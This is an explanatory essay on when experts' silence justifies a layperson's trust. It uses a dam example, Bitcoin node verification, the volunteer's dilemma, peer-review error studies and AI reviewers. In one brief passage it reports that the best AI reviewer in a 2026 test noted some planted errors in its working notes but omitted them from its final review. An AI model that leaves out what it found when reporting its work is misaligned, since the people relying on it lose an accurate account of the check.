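The formula has no variable for premises 3 and 6. Silence raises the probability of the claim that engineers had the chance to refute, but the shopkeeper may be relying on a different claim. Suppose the file contains only a calculation that the dam would survive a thousand-year flood with its drains clear, and silence makes this calculation 71 per cent likely to be right. The shopkeeper is relying on the leaflet's claim that the dam is safe in any conditions. If that claim is true in four out of five cases where the calculation is right, and in none where it is wrong, she should think it about 56 per cent likely. Higher values of *c*, *d*, *r* and *s* would not close this gap, because they concern only the calculation.

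Premise 6 depends on what else the shopkeeper knows. Philosophers call a consideration that takes away a person's justification a "defeater". Palermos reports that Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two types of defeater, doubts the hearer has, which may be mistaken, and doubts she ought to have. If the shopkeeper has heard from a usually careful friend that the company bribes inspectors, she has a doubt. If the local paper reported a conviction for bribery and she dismissed it, she ought to have one. In both cases she may lack warrant for relying on the silence, even if the inspectors are now honest and all four values are high. A doubt based only on dislike of inspectors can stop her from believing them just as effectively, but it is not a good reason to distrust them.

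### When objections do reach her

The assumption that true claims never raise an alarm is unrealistic. In December 2012 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush online while he was still alive, and a crank can attack a sound dam as easily as an unsound one. Suppose the shopkeeper has some chance of hearing a groundless alarm, and the chance is the same for safe and unsafe dams. Hearing nothing is then exactly as strong evidence of safety as before, because groundless alarms make silence less likely by the same proportion in both cases. But an alarm no longer proves a fault. If the chance is one half and the other values are those in the top row of the table, residents will hear an alarm for 50 per cent of safe dams and 79 per cent of unsafe ones. Hearing one should lower the shopkeeper's probability that her dam is safe only from 50 to about 39 per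 cent.

Someone is always raising an alarm about a subject as public as vaccines, so a layperson can't rely on the absence of objections and needs some other way to discount bad ones. Hrishikesh Joshi argued in 2025 that experts must publicly answer even poor objections, because laypeople can't tell them from good ones and would otherwise lose their warrant for trusting experts. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, replies that if this were right, no answer would help, since someone who can't recognise a good objection can't recognise a good answer either. He instead proposes a version of Goldberg's reasoning, on which experts would have dealt with the objection by now if it were good. To rely on this, a layperson must be justified in believing that experts would have addressed the objection if it had deserved it, that they would have changed their minds if it had been strong enough,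 and that she would have heard if they had.

Levy accepts that this reasoning fails for minor or obscure matters. If a video claimed that the Santorini volcano erupted around 2500 BCE, about nine centuries earlier than researchers had thought, he could not dismiss it in this way, because he has no reason to expect the media to report a change of expert opinion about the date. He thinks the reasoning still protects the broad outlines of beliefs that are central to public policy, and so works "when and where it really matters". That does little to help the shopkeeper, because the seepage under one dam matters enormously to one town, but national media may be no more interested in it than in the date of the eruption.

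Levy's argument also assumes something the layperson is trying to find out. According to Levy, someone who is justified in thinking that the experts are reliable is thereby justified in thinking that they answer and learn from good objections. This explains how warranted trust can survive a stream of bad objections, but it cannot give that trust to someone who does not yet know whether the experts are reliable.

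It also matters who has stayed silent. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, which models such cases with probabilities, suggests that a silent person often wants his audience to believe something but also needs to be accurate, so his silence implies that he doesn't believe what he would like to say. The company would like to say that the residents' engineer is wrong about the seepage, so if it hasn't answered him after a year, its engineers may well think he is right. If the residents' engineer goes through the file hoping to find a fault and reports none, his silence is stronger evidence that he found none than a company engineer's silence would be, and his *r* in the formula is higher.

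### Whether she can know the values

An obvious objection is that the shopkeeper has no idea what values *c*, *d*, *r* and *s* have. To estimate how often engineers miss errors in seepage calculations, she would apparently need to know a good deal about such calculations, and then she would not really be a layperson.

The objection has little force if warranted trust requires only a reliable process. Levy says that his version of the reasoning is reliabilist in this way. Warrant depends on whether the experts are in fact reliable and news of their opinions spreads, and there may be no internal difference between someone who rightly dismisses bad objections to good science and someone who wrongly dismisses good objections to bad science. On this reading, the true values of *c*, *d*, *r* and *s* matter, whatever the shopkeeper thinks they are. Of the two shopkeepers below different dams, only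 the one whose company's file engineers regularly check could then be warranted.

But under Goldberg's own reliabilism, the shopkeeper's belief isn't justified just because her dam happens to be one that engineers have checked. According to Palermos, Goldberg requires that her expectation of hearing about faults match the coverage she actually has. He also distinguishes between a way of forming beliefs that is reliable in the present circumstances and one that is reliable wherever people standardly use it. Justification requires the wider reliability, and knowledge requires both. Suppose the shopkeeper stops worrying whenever any company says that its figures are public. The habit is reliable for this dam, but if most such figures go unread, it is unreliable overall, and her belief about the dam is not justified even though engineers have gone through the file.

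If she needs reasons of her own, the four letters stand for her estimates, and she has to get them from somewhere. They don't have to be exact. Suppose she accepts the other values in the table but can say only that *c* is between 0.1 and 0.9. Her probability that the dam is safe should then be between 52 and 71 per cent. If she thinks *c* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 and rules out everything in between, she can average the two products, which gives about 60 per cent. If her range for any of the four includes zero, she may be left at 50 per cent.

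A rough range is more useful for showing that silence is weak evidence than for showing that it is strong. She can conclude that silence means little if she learns that just one of the four values is low. She might find out, for example, that no engineer has ever asked the company for the supporting survey, or that the town's only newspaper closed before the file came out. Before she can conclude that silence means a lot, she needs good grounds for thinking that all four are high, and some of these grounds are hard for a layperson to get.

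She can also try to estimate the whole product at once. Suppose she reads about twenty dams that turned out to be faulty and finds that engineers had publicly warned about twelve of them beforehand. That suggests *cdrs* is about 0.6, and she needs no opinion on how often engineers check files or what they tend to miss. The estimate is probably too high, because her list leaves out dams with faults that nobody has discovered. It also assumes that her own dam gets as much attention as the others did. Even so, she can collect and understand this evidence, so the objection doesn't show that someone who needs reasons can never have them. It still shows that a company's bare statement that experts can check its figures gives her very little to put into the formula.

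### Arguments that need fewer premises

The six premises describe the most direct way for expert checking to help a layperson, but three other ways need fewer premises. The first is deterrence. If dam owners expect that engineers would find a fault and that the town would hear of it, fewer of them will claim that an unsafe dam is safe. The shopkeeper then has more reason to believe a safety claim even before she considers any lack of objections, and even if nobody checks this particular dam. Deterrence does less to prevent honest mistakes.

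An open challenge gives outsiders a reason to look for faults. The company might promise a large sum to anyone who finds one. The shopkeeper would then depend less on the honesty of a particular checker, because a challenger who found a fault would gain by announcing it. She would still need to know that the challenge was real and that capable people had tried.

Finally, laypeople can sometimes take part in the check themselves, as voters do when they watch officials count ballots. They don't have to rely on anyone else's report for the part they do.

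## How many people check when anyone may

The first premise, that someone competent checks the claim, should hold most easily where the materials are public and checking takes little effort. Bitcoin, a digital currency with no bank behind it, comes close to meeting these conditions. Thousands of computers test every payment against a fixed set of rules, and anyone can add another by installing a free program. Enthusiasts sum up the idea as "don't trust, verify". An owner of bitcoin who doesn't run the program is a layperson about the payment record, even if she writes software for a living.

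### Full nodes and light clients

Bitcoin groups payments into blocks, about one every ten minutes. Each block has a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by searching for a number that makes its hash begin with enough zeros. The search takes a great deal of electricity, but anyone can confirm the result with a single calculation. Each block also contains the hash of the one before it, so a person who alters an old payment has to redo the search for that block and every later one.

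Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008) set out a scheme in which a full node accepts a block only if every payment in it is valid and spends coins that nobody has already spent. The node checks the signatures and checks that miners haven't awarded themselves more new coins than the rules allow. It discards any block that breaks a rule, however much electricity went into it. The paper argued that even an attacker with most of the computing power therefore could not create money out of nothing or take coins that had never been his. He could only take back payments he had recently made.

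Section 8 of the paper describes a less demanding method, now usually called a light client, which keeps only the block headers. These are 80 bytes each and add up to about 4.2 megabytes a year. Each header contains the proof that a miner did the search and one hash that stands for all the payments in the block. The miner gets this hash by hashing the payments, then hashing the results in pairs until one is left. For a block of 4,000 payments, a light client needs only twelve of the intermediate hashes to recalculate the final one from its own payment. If the result matches the hash in the header, the payment is in the block.

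This doesn't show that the payer's coins existed, or that the rest of the block followed the rules. The user can see only that a node accepted the payment and that miners have added blocks after it. That is still some evidence that the payment is valid, because a miner who puts an invalid payment in a block wastes his electricity if full nodes reject it. The paper says that an attacker who overpowered the network could fool light clients with invented payments for as long as he continued to overpower it, and that businesses receiving frequent payments would probably run their own nodes.

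### Nodes, owners and servers

Bitnodes' *Network Snapshot* (2026) listed 25,191 reachable Bitcoin nodes on 23 February 2026. *Crypto Market Sizing 2025* (2026), from the exchange Crypto.com, estimated that 365 million people owned bitcoin in December 2025, or roughly 14,500 owners per node. Both figures are rough. The exchange assumed that everyone who had ever used bitcoin still owned some, and it took several of its inputs from its own customers. Protos' *Bitcoin node counters go dark following Bitnodes expiry* (2026) gave other estimates of the number of nodes, from under 2,500 to nearly 350,000. Even the highest implies about a thousand owners per node. Far fewer people use bitcoin on a given day. iProUP's *Por qué las direcciones activas de Bitcoin retroceden más de 30%* (2026) put active addresses in July at about 610,000 a day, or 24 for each node on the Bitnodes list.

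Ethereum, a network that runs programs as well as recording payments, had a similar gap between what users could check and what they did. In *My first impressions of web3* (2022), the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike describes building two applications on it and looking at where they and his wallet got their information. A phone or browser can't practically hold the whole record, so it has to ask a server, and almost every application asked one of two companies, Infura or Alchemy. MetaMask, a popular wallet, took a user's balance from Infura, recent payments from Etherscan and digital collectibles from the marketplace OpenSea, and verified none of the answers. The companies didn't sign their answers either, so a user who received a false one could not have proved it afterwards. When OpenSea removed a collectible he had made, it disappeared from his wallet too, although the blockchain still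 recorded it.

His explanation was that people do not want to run their own servers and never will. *In response to Moxie's doubts on web3, and about ultra light clients* agreed with his criticisms but not his scepticism, since a wallet can ask a company's server for a proof along with each answer. Ethereum has supported this since an upgrade in October 2021. A committee of 512 randomly chosen validators, the participants who approve blocks, signs each new block header, and a light client checks the server's answer against that header. In 2022 the investment firm a16z released Helios, a free program that runs between the wallet and the server and does this checking.

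A wallet that works this way in 2026 no longer has to trust Infura for a balance, but it still relies on the committee for the block's validity. The method also helps only people whose wallets use it. Ethereum's full nodes are fairly concentrated. Asianet Newsable's *ARK, Glassnode Rank Bitcoin Most Decentralized* reports that about 49 per cent of them run on cloud providers, and about 20 per cent on Amazon alone, while 16 per cent of Bitcoin's are in data centres. These figures come from *The Decentralization Spectrum*, by Glassnode and ARK Invest, which sells a Bitcoin fund.

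### Why too few people check

Even miners have a reason not to check, which Luu, Teutsch and colleagues called the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015). An Ethereum miner is supposed to rerun the programs in a block before building on it, but the network pays only for new blocks, and a miner who skips the work gets a head start on the next one. An attacker can exploit this by filling a block with programs that take a long time to run, so that miners must either fall behind by checking it or risk building on a false result.

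Something similar happened to Bitcoin on 4 July 2015, just after a rule change. One miner produced a block that broke the new rule, and other miners built on it without checking it. According to the notice on bitcoin.org, miners with about half of the network's computing power were not fully validating blocks at the time. Up-to-date full nodes rejected the resulting chain of six blocks. Light clients could not detect that the blocks were invalid, and the notice advised people with such wallets to wait for thirty more blocks than usual before relying on a payment.

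The sociologist Andreas Diekmann gave the more general problem its standard form in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). In his game, everyone in a group gains *U* if at least one person does a job, and whoever does it pays a cost *K*. Suppose there are *N* people and each leaves the job undone with probability *q*. Someone who does it ends up with *U* − *K*. Someone who doesn't still gets *U*, unless all the others leave it too, so on average she gets *U*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)). If one option paid better, everybody would choose it, so the game settles where the two are equal:

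*q*^(*N*−1) = *K*/*U*, and so P(nobody does it) = *q*^*N* = (*K*/*U*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

If the burden of checking is a tenth of its benefit to each person, the chance that nobody checks is 1 per cent with two potential checkers and approaches 10 per cent as the group grows.

| People who could check | Each one checks (cost a tenth of benefit) | Nobody checks (cost a tenth of benefit) | Nobody checks (cost half of benefit) |
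|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 25% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 46% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% | 50% |
| Very many | close to 0 | 10% | 50% |

So adding people who are free to check makes it slightly less likely that anyone does. A company that says thousands of engineers could read its file gives the shopkeeper no more reason to expect that one will than if it said ten could. But the drop is small when the cost of checking is low. If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, *c*, the probability that someone checks, never falls below 0.9. It falls much further when the cost is high or a check seems unlikely to find anything.

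If a resident's house is worth 200,000 dollars and she thinks the dam has a one in a thousand chance of destroying it, a check that removed this risk would be worth about 200 dollars to her, far less than a month of an engineer's time costs. In Diekmann's game, nobody checks when the cost exceeds the benefit to each person, even if a thousand households in the same position could easily afford an engineer together. A good reputation makes this worse, because the safer people think the dam is, the less a check is worth to them.

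Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that people in larger groups volunteered less often, as Diekmann predicted, but that outcomes with no volunteer became rarer, contrary to his model. Some people volunteer when they shouldn't under the model, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. People also differ in how burdensome checking is for them and how much they have at stake. A dam engineer who lives below the dam might read the file whatever her neighbours do.

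Counting Bitcoin's nodes also depended on volunteers. The developer Addy Yeow ran Bitnodes from 2013, at first with a company's support, until its domain expired on 3 May 2026. Several other node counters turned out to have been repeating its data. Protos noted that the only reward for counting nodes is the satisfaction of informing the public. Somebody did fill the gap, as *Live Bitcoin DNS seeders and crawler datasets* (2026), a list from July, includes a working copy of the Bitnodes software with records from 10 May. It also includes two other sources that had stopped updating.

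### Two faults in public code

A full node checks every block automatically, but its owner usually trusts the program without checking it. The ten most common versions in the February snapshot, which made up about 68 per cent of all nodes, came from one family of code. Thousands of machines would repeat a mistake in that code, just as followers repeat their guru's opinion.

In March 2017 the developers of Bitcoin Core, the main version of the software, released a version that skipped a test they believed to be redundant. The test rejected any payment that spent the same coin twice within itself. At first, such a payment could only crash a node. After another change, released that September, a miner could have used one to create coins out of nothing. Nodes would have accepted the block, although Nakamoto had argued that honest nodes would prevent this.

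On 17 September 2018 a developer known as awemany, who worked on software for the rival currency Bitcoin Cash, reported the crash. Less than three hours later Matt Corallo, a Bitcoin Core developer, realised that the fault also allowed inflation. The developers released a fix the next day and disclosed the full problem, now catalogued as CVE-2018-17144, on 20 September. The fault had been in released public code for eighteen months, and in its more dangerous form for a year.

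Heartbleed was a fault in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. One feature let a computer send a short message and ask for it back, but the code didn't check that the message was as long as the sender claimed. An attacker could send a single byte, claim it was 64 kilobytes, and receive that much of the server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. The faulty version came out on 14 March 2012, and the public learned of the problem on 7 April 2014, after Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish security company Codenomicon had found it independently. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation behind OpenSSL, said it typically received about 2,000 dollars a year in donations.

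The two cases show that code millions of people depend on can stay open to inspection for a year or two with a serious error in it. They don't prove that nobody read the code. A colleague reviewed the OpenSSL change before its release and missed the error, so some of the delay came from a failure to spot it, not from a lack of checkers. Well-known failures are also a biased sample, because faults caught in the first week don't become famous.

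### AI answers with links to their sources

Reading Bitcoin's code takes programming skill, but ordinary readers can check many AI answers by opening a linked source and seeing whether it supports the statement. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI-written summary, they clicked a link in the summary in 1 per cent of visits and an ordinary search result in 8 per cent. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits. Most of the summaries cited at least three sources.

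A click is a crude measure of checking, since somebody who looks up the height of a mountain may reasonably stop at the summary, and a person who opens a source may not read it. Later studies have asked people about more demanding work. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built an AI system that helps write reviews of scientific literature and needs the user's approval at each stage before it continues. Of 63 postgraduates, researchers and professionals who tried it, 22 said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. The participants had some ability to check, and the system had a built-in place to do it. But they said this after a short session, and they might be more careful with a review under their own names.

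Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, compared the share of people who thought an AI solution was correct with the share of solutions that were. In the worst case the gap was 80.8 percentage points. Participants' ability to verify a solution also fell short of their belief in it by up to 16.8 points, which is about four people in a sample of only 23 from one German campus. The study is better evidence that such gaps exist than of their usual size.

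People can check claims when someone gives them the task and the tools. Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, asked 22 people to test the claims in an article against its data, using a browser extension with AI tools, tables and charts. Some started with the AI's verdict and confirmed it by hand, some examined the data first, and others did both side by side. Participants often used charts to check the AI, and trusted it less when its outputs were inconsistent. The study doesn't show how many would have checked without being asked.

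Readers probably leave these links unopened because they think the answer is likely to be right and the check isn't worth even a minute. The volunteer's dilemma doesn't explain their choice, because a person who asks a chatbot about her own medicine would do all the work of checking and get most of the benefit, so she has nobody to leave the job to.

### When a few checkers protect everyone

Low rates of individual checking don't by themselves refute the first premise, since one competent checker can be enough. Thousands of full nodes check every new Bitcoin block, so *c* is close to one for breaches of the rules that the software tests. If all 365 million owners ran nodes, they would mostly repeat each other's checks. In September 2018 a single report led to a fix within about a day, which protected owners who had never seen the code.

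This works only if warnings spread faster than the harm. Heartbleed's discoverers quickly reached the administrators of most large sites, but attackers also learned from the announcement what to look for. Someone used the bug to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers before the Canada Revenue Agency had patched its systems.

The layperson also has to rely on the same thing the experts checked. Every node receives the same blocks, so a fault found by one affects them all. But a wallet's server could send a false balance to one customer and correct balances to everybody else, and no expert would see the false one. Moxie considered the argument that users could leave a company that misbehaved, and called it a very simplistic view of how platforms work. If the server's answers are unsigned, users also might not find out about the misbehavior. A chatbot may likewise write a new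 answer for each user. Researchers can measure how often a model makes mistakes, but a particular reader can't tell from that rate whether her answer is wrong. The shopkeeper is better off because the company published one file for the whole town, so one competent reader could check it for everyone.

The shopkeeper is worse off than a light client's user when someone raises an alarm. Nakamoto suggested that full nodes could warn light clients about an invalid block, and that the user's software would then download the block and confirm the fault itself. A false warning would waste a little of the user's time. If an engineer warns the town about seepage, the shopkeeper has no program to check whether he is right.

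## How often expert checkers catch errors

As happened with Heartbleed, a competent person can check something and still miss a serious error. It is hard to measure how often this happens in ordinary documents because nobody knows how many errors they contain. Researchers therefore insert known errors into a document, send it to specialists, and count how many the specialists report. Most of these experiments have studied peer review, in which a scientific journal asks a few researchers, usually unpaid, to read a manuscript and advise the editor on whether to publish it.

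### Planted errors in medical manuscripts

Two teams published such experiments in 1998. William Baxt and colleagues invented a drug trial, wrote it up with ten major errors, and sent it to the reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who returned a review found about a third of the major errors, and two thirds did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn inserted eight weaknesses into a paper for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The 221 reviewers who sent reports mentioned two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports changed the number of errors they found.

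The largest of these experiments also took place at the *BMJ*. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes how 607 reviewers received the same three papers over several months. Each was a published report of a randomised trial, which assigns participants to treatments by chance, and the researchers had added nine major and five minor errors to it. Reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 per cent.

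After the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop and others got exercises to do at home. About four in five of those who answered expected their reviews to improve. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the workshop group then found an average of 2.96 major errors in the second paper and the home-study group 3.14, against 2.13 for reviewers with no training. Six months after the training, both groups were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, covers ten trials of reviewer training in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* Only one, apparently this one, measured the errors that reviewers found.

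These counts probably understate what the reviewers noticed. One reviewer of the paper with eight errors later wrote to Times Higher Education that the review had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable, and offered a fuller list on request. A reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to go on. In the 607-reviewer trial, reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who didn't. A preliminary study of 12 *BMJ* articles, presented at the Peer Review Congress, concluded that the journal's whole process, which involves editors as well as outside reviewers, was effective at catching study errors.

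For a layperson, how many errors a reviewer lists matters less than whether the reviewer raises an alarm. If a paper has nine major errors and a reviewer has a 29 per cent chance of finding each one independently, she will find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. But 24 per cent of the untrained reviewers did not recommend rejecting the second paper. The company's dam calculation might contain only one serious error, the seepage figure, in which case the rate for a single error is the better guide. Changing *d* from 0.8 to 0.3 in the top row of the earlier table lowers the shopkeeper's probability that the dam is safe, after hearing no alarm, from 71 to 56 per cent.

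Journal reviewers and dam engineers work under different conditions. The *BMJ* reviewers were unpaid and knew that the three papers were part of a study, and fewer than half of those the researchers approached agreed to take part.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If two reviewers each find 30 per cent of serious errors and their misses are independent, 49 per cent of those errors (0.7 × 0.7) will get past both.

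Independence requires more than reviewers who don't talk to each other. Some errors are harder to see than others, and a hard error is hard for both reviewers. In the *BMJ* trial, over 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed that its method of assigning participants by chance was biased, while errors about the context of the study tended to escape everyone. Let *m* be the probability that a typical reviewer misses a particular error. Two reviewers both miss it with probability *m*², and averaged over all errors this comes to

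average of *m*² = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*.

If two reviewers work independently and each finds 30 per cent of errors on average, 49 per cent of errors get past both when every error is equally hard to find. More get through when some errors are harder to find than others. For example, if each reviewer has a 55 per cent chance of finding any given error in one half of the errors and a 5 per cent chance in the other half, the average is still 30 per cent, but the variance in detection rates is 0.0625 and 55 per cent of errors get past both reviewers. The gap between the two cases widens as the journal adds reviewers.

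| Reviewers | Errors that pass if all are equally hard to find | Errors that pass if half are easy and half hard | Errors that pass if every reviewer misses the same ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 55% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 47% | 70% |
| 5 | 17% | 40% | 70% |
| 10 | 3% | 30% | 70% |

In the third column, ten reviewers catch almost all the easy errors but miss more than half of the hard ones. Adding a reviewer with different strengths helps more than adding another similar one. If the second reviewer finds 55 per cent of the hard errors and only 5 per cent of the easy ones, 43 per cent of errors pass, about the same as with four reviewers of the usual kind. The residents below the dam would gain more from one engineer who specialises in seepage than from several who would all accept the company's figure because they learned the same rule of thumb.

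### AI reviewers

The newer planted-error tests mostly use AI systems as reviewers. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several on 115 papers, each with one error planted in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The best system reported 27 per cent of the errors, and three others reported between 15 and 21 per cent. The best system had recorded some of the errors in its working notes but left them out of its final review, so its score understates how many it found.

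Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used a broader range of errors. They had AI models plant 357 errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 on machine learning. The errors ranged from typos and wrong signs to conclusions that contradicted the abstract. Twelve reviewing systems each found between 1 and 81 per cent of them. Much of the variation came from the choice of model. Given the same one-sentence request to write a referee report on an astrophysics paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 61 per cent of the errors, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found 37 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12 per cent. The best three systems caught more than half of even the subtle errors. Two small models trained on thousands of real machine-learning reviews found almost nothing, even in machine-learning papers.

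So a reader learns very little from "an AI has reviewed this" unless she knows which system did it and with what instructions. The figures are also little help in judging whether AI reviewers are better than human ones. A reader could locate the planted errors in the text, whereas many of the *BMJ* errors were faults in trial design. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test for missing controls or inadequate experiments. They also built one of the two best systems, Skepthical, and used AI models to judge the reviews, with a human check on only one paper.

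False alarms matter too, because a layperson can't tell them from real ones. Most of the systems had a false-alarm rate below 10 per cent on papers without planted errors. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable, and those from the frontier systems were wrong 30 per cent of the time in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning. If a resident asked a chatbot to go through the dam file and it objected to an equation, she would have reason to ask an engineer before moving house.

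### What replication projects measure

Planted errors measure how well reviewers spot mistakes, while replication projects retest published claims that reviewers have already approved. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* distinguishes three kinds of retest. Reproducing a result means rerunning the same analysis on the same data, testing its robustness means analysing the same data in other ways, and replicating it means asking the same question with new data.

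In the best-known replication project, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies. Almost all the originals had statistically significant results, but only 36 per cent of the repeats did. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 of them replicated. The repeats found effects about half as large on average. The latest project, SCORE, was funded by the American defence research agency DARPA and involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The project's *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 164 papers from 54 journals. About 49 per cent gave a significant result in the original direction. The median correlation, a measure of how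 strongly two things go together, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Success rates ranged from 29 to 75 per cent across thirteen definitions of replication.

Reviewers did not necessarily miss an error in the half of these papers that failed to replicate. A team can do everything correctly and still get a significant result by chance, which reviewers could not detect from the manuscript. The SCORE researchers repeated only positive results, so some decline was to be expected. The repeat study can also be flawed, or differ from the original in a way that matters. For example, a 2009 study that showed American voters pictures of President Obama cannot be repeated under the same conditions now that he is out of office. A paper with a serious mistake can also replicate if its conclusion happens to be true.

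The replication rate also depends on how many of the submitted claims were false. Suppose for simplicity that true claims always replicate, false ones never do, and reviewers approve every true claim. If 40 per cent of submitted claims are true and reviewers stop 30 per cent of the false ones, 49 per cent of published claims will replicate. If only 20 per cent are true and reviewers stop 75 per cent of the false ones, 50 per cent will. Because poor reviewers and good ones can produce nearly the same replication rate, we can't work out *d* from the rate alone. A layperson can still use the rate to judge how much to rely on a published claim of this kind, which may be what she wants to know.

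Reproducing a study's results is closer to the kind of checking that matters for the dam. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), by Abel Brodeur and colleagues, reports how small teams reanalysed 110 recent papers using the original data and code. The teams could reproduce more than 85 per cent of the published claims. When they analysed the data in other reasonable ways, 72 per cent of the significant estimates remained significant in the same direction. Three papers lost every significant result they had reported. These figures are probably optimistic, because all the papers came from leading journals that require authors to share their materials. The other 28 per cent of estimates are not all errors that reviewers should have caught, because a result that depends on one defensible choice isn't necessarily a mistake.

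### What helps checkers find more

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that the *BMJ* reviewers spent just under two hours on a paper. Brodeur's teams worked for an average of 13 days. They also had the data and code, where they could find coding errors and unreported decisions that a reader of the article can't see. Neither project randomly gave some checkers more time than others, so it remains uncertain how much the extra time alone contributed to what Brodeur's teams found.

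The benefit of access is easier to see in the AI tests, where Zubeldia and colleagues could change one thing at a time. On astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 12 percentage points more numerical errors and 16 points more mathematical ones when it could run code. In machine learning, where there was less to calculate, the gain was not significant. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could download the papers that an article cited but never did, and it caught 27 per cent of the false citations in astrophysics, compared with 47 per cent for Skepthical, which had to read the cited papers. Similarly, if a journal only makes data available to reviewers, few of them may open it, and Western University notes that most papers don't come with data at all.

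Evidence on checklists is mixed. Cochrane reports that emails reminding reviewers to check reporting checklists probably had little or no effect, based on two trials with 421 manuscripts. But when Zubeldia and colleagues replaced a one-sentence request to Claude Code with detailed instructions on what to examine, its detection rate rose by 32 percentage points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning, even though it never ran the algebra software they recommended. The *BMJ* home-study package, which took reviewers through exercises, involved more work than an email reminder, but its effect faded.

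Studies disagree on whether specialised reviewers do better. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews, and found that formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict better reviews. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites contrary data and suggests that journals hire statistical editors. Editors' ratings are a weak test, since an editor may prefer a courteous and thorough review that misses the main error. Brodeur's project measured something closer to detection. Teams with more coding experience found fewer results to be robust, so they probably noticed problems that others overlooked. Experience of reviewing does not seem to help in the same way. EASE's *Performance of scientific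 peer reviewers* (2011) summarises a 14-year study at one journal in which editors' ratings of most reviewers slowly fell.

### Whether errors come out later

Defenders of peer review can reply that its main job is to pick out work worth reading, and that other scientists will find the errors when they use that work. This reply has some merit, since no reviewer can detect a chance result, and a claim that many people build on gets far more scrutiny than two reviewers could give it.

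Journals that select for importance may let more errors through. In a sample of 200 papers from the SCORE journals, about 90 per cent of the claims were statistically significant, which is hard to explain unless journals or authors leave out results that are not. When they do, results that reach significance by chance are more likely to be published than results that miss it by chance. Reviewers also seem to be less critical of positive results. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues sent reviewers two versions of an invented manuscript with identical methods, one reporting a positive result and the other no effect. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no effect and scored the methods higher in the positive one.

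Later correction can also be slow. The SCORE papers date from 2009 to 2018, and the replications appeared in 2026. The programme began with 3,900 papers and completed replications of 164, because the others were ineligible, were beyond its resources, or had no suitable researcher available. Brodeur's teams were faster because they could start from the original authors' files. Their results on papers from 2022 and 2023 were ready by mid-2025.

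Some errors last much longer. Gizmodo reported that the journal *Paediatrics & Child Health* had added a disclaimer to 138 case reports, some dating back to 2000, because the patients in them were fictional. By then, other articles had cited the cases 218 times as fact. This is an extreme example and doesn't show how long a typical error survives. It does show that readers may not learn of a correction when it is made, since a doctor who reads one of the citing articles may never see the disclaimer. Similarly, if an engineer corrects the dam's seepage figure ten years after the company published it, the correction helps the shopkeeper only if it comes before the flood and somebody in the town hears about it.

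## Whether what was checked is what was announced: AI-written proofs of 2026

Human reviewers miss most of the serious errors that researchers plant in a manuscript. Mathematicians have a checker that misses almost none, but someone must first write the proof as computer code. In the autumn of 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced solutions to one famous problem and part of another, with such code for both. When a checker is this likely to find an error, the doubtful premise is the third, which requires the checker to examine the same claim that the layperson has to decide whether to believe.

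### What Lean checks

A written proof leaves out many steps that a trained reader can supply, and mistakes in those steps tend to go unnoticed. In a formal proof, the author spells out every step in a language such as Lean. A small program, the kernel, then tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones. If one doesn't, the code fails to compile. Translating a written proof into this form could take months or even years, as Scientific American reported in August 2026, but AI systems have made it much faster.

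The kernel doesn't check whether the conclusion is the one people care about. Mathematicians have tried since 1742 to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes a Lean file that defines a prime as any odd number. The theorem then has a very short proof, because every even number greater than two is the sum of one and another odd number. Lean would accept the proof, and the author could still name the theorem after Goldbach.

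An author can also accidentally write a statement that is true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, every dam that is both full and dry will survive any flood, because there are no such dams, and Lean would accept a proof of that too.

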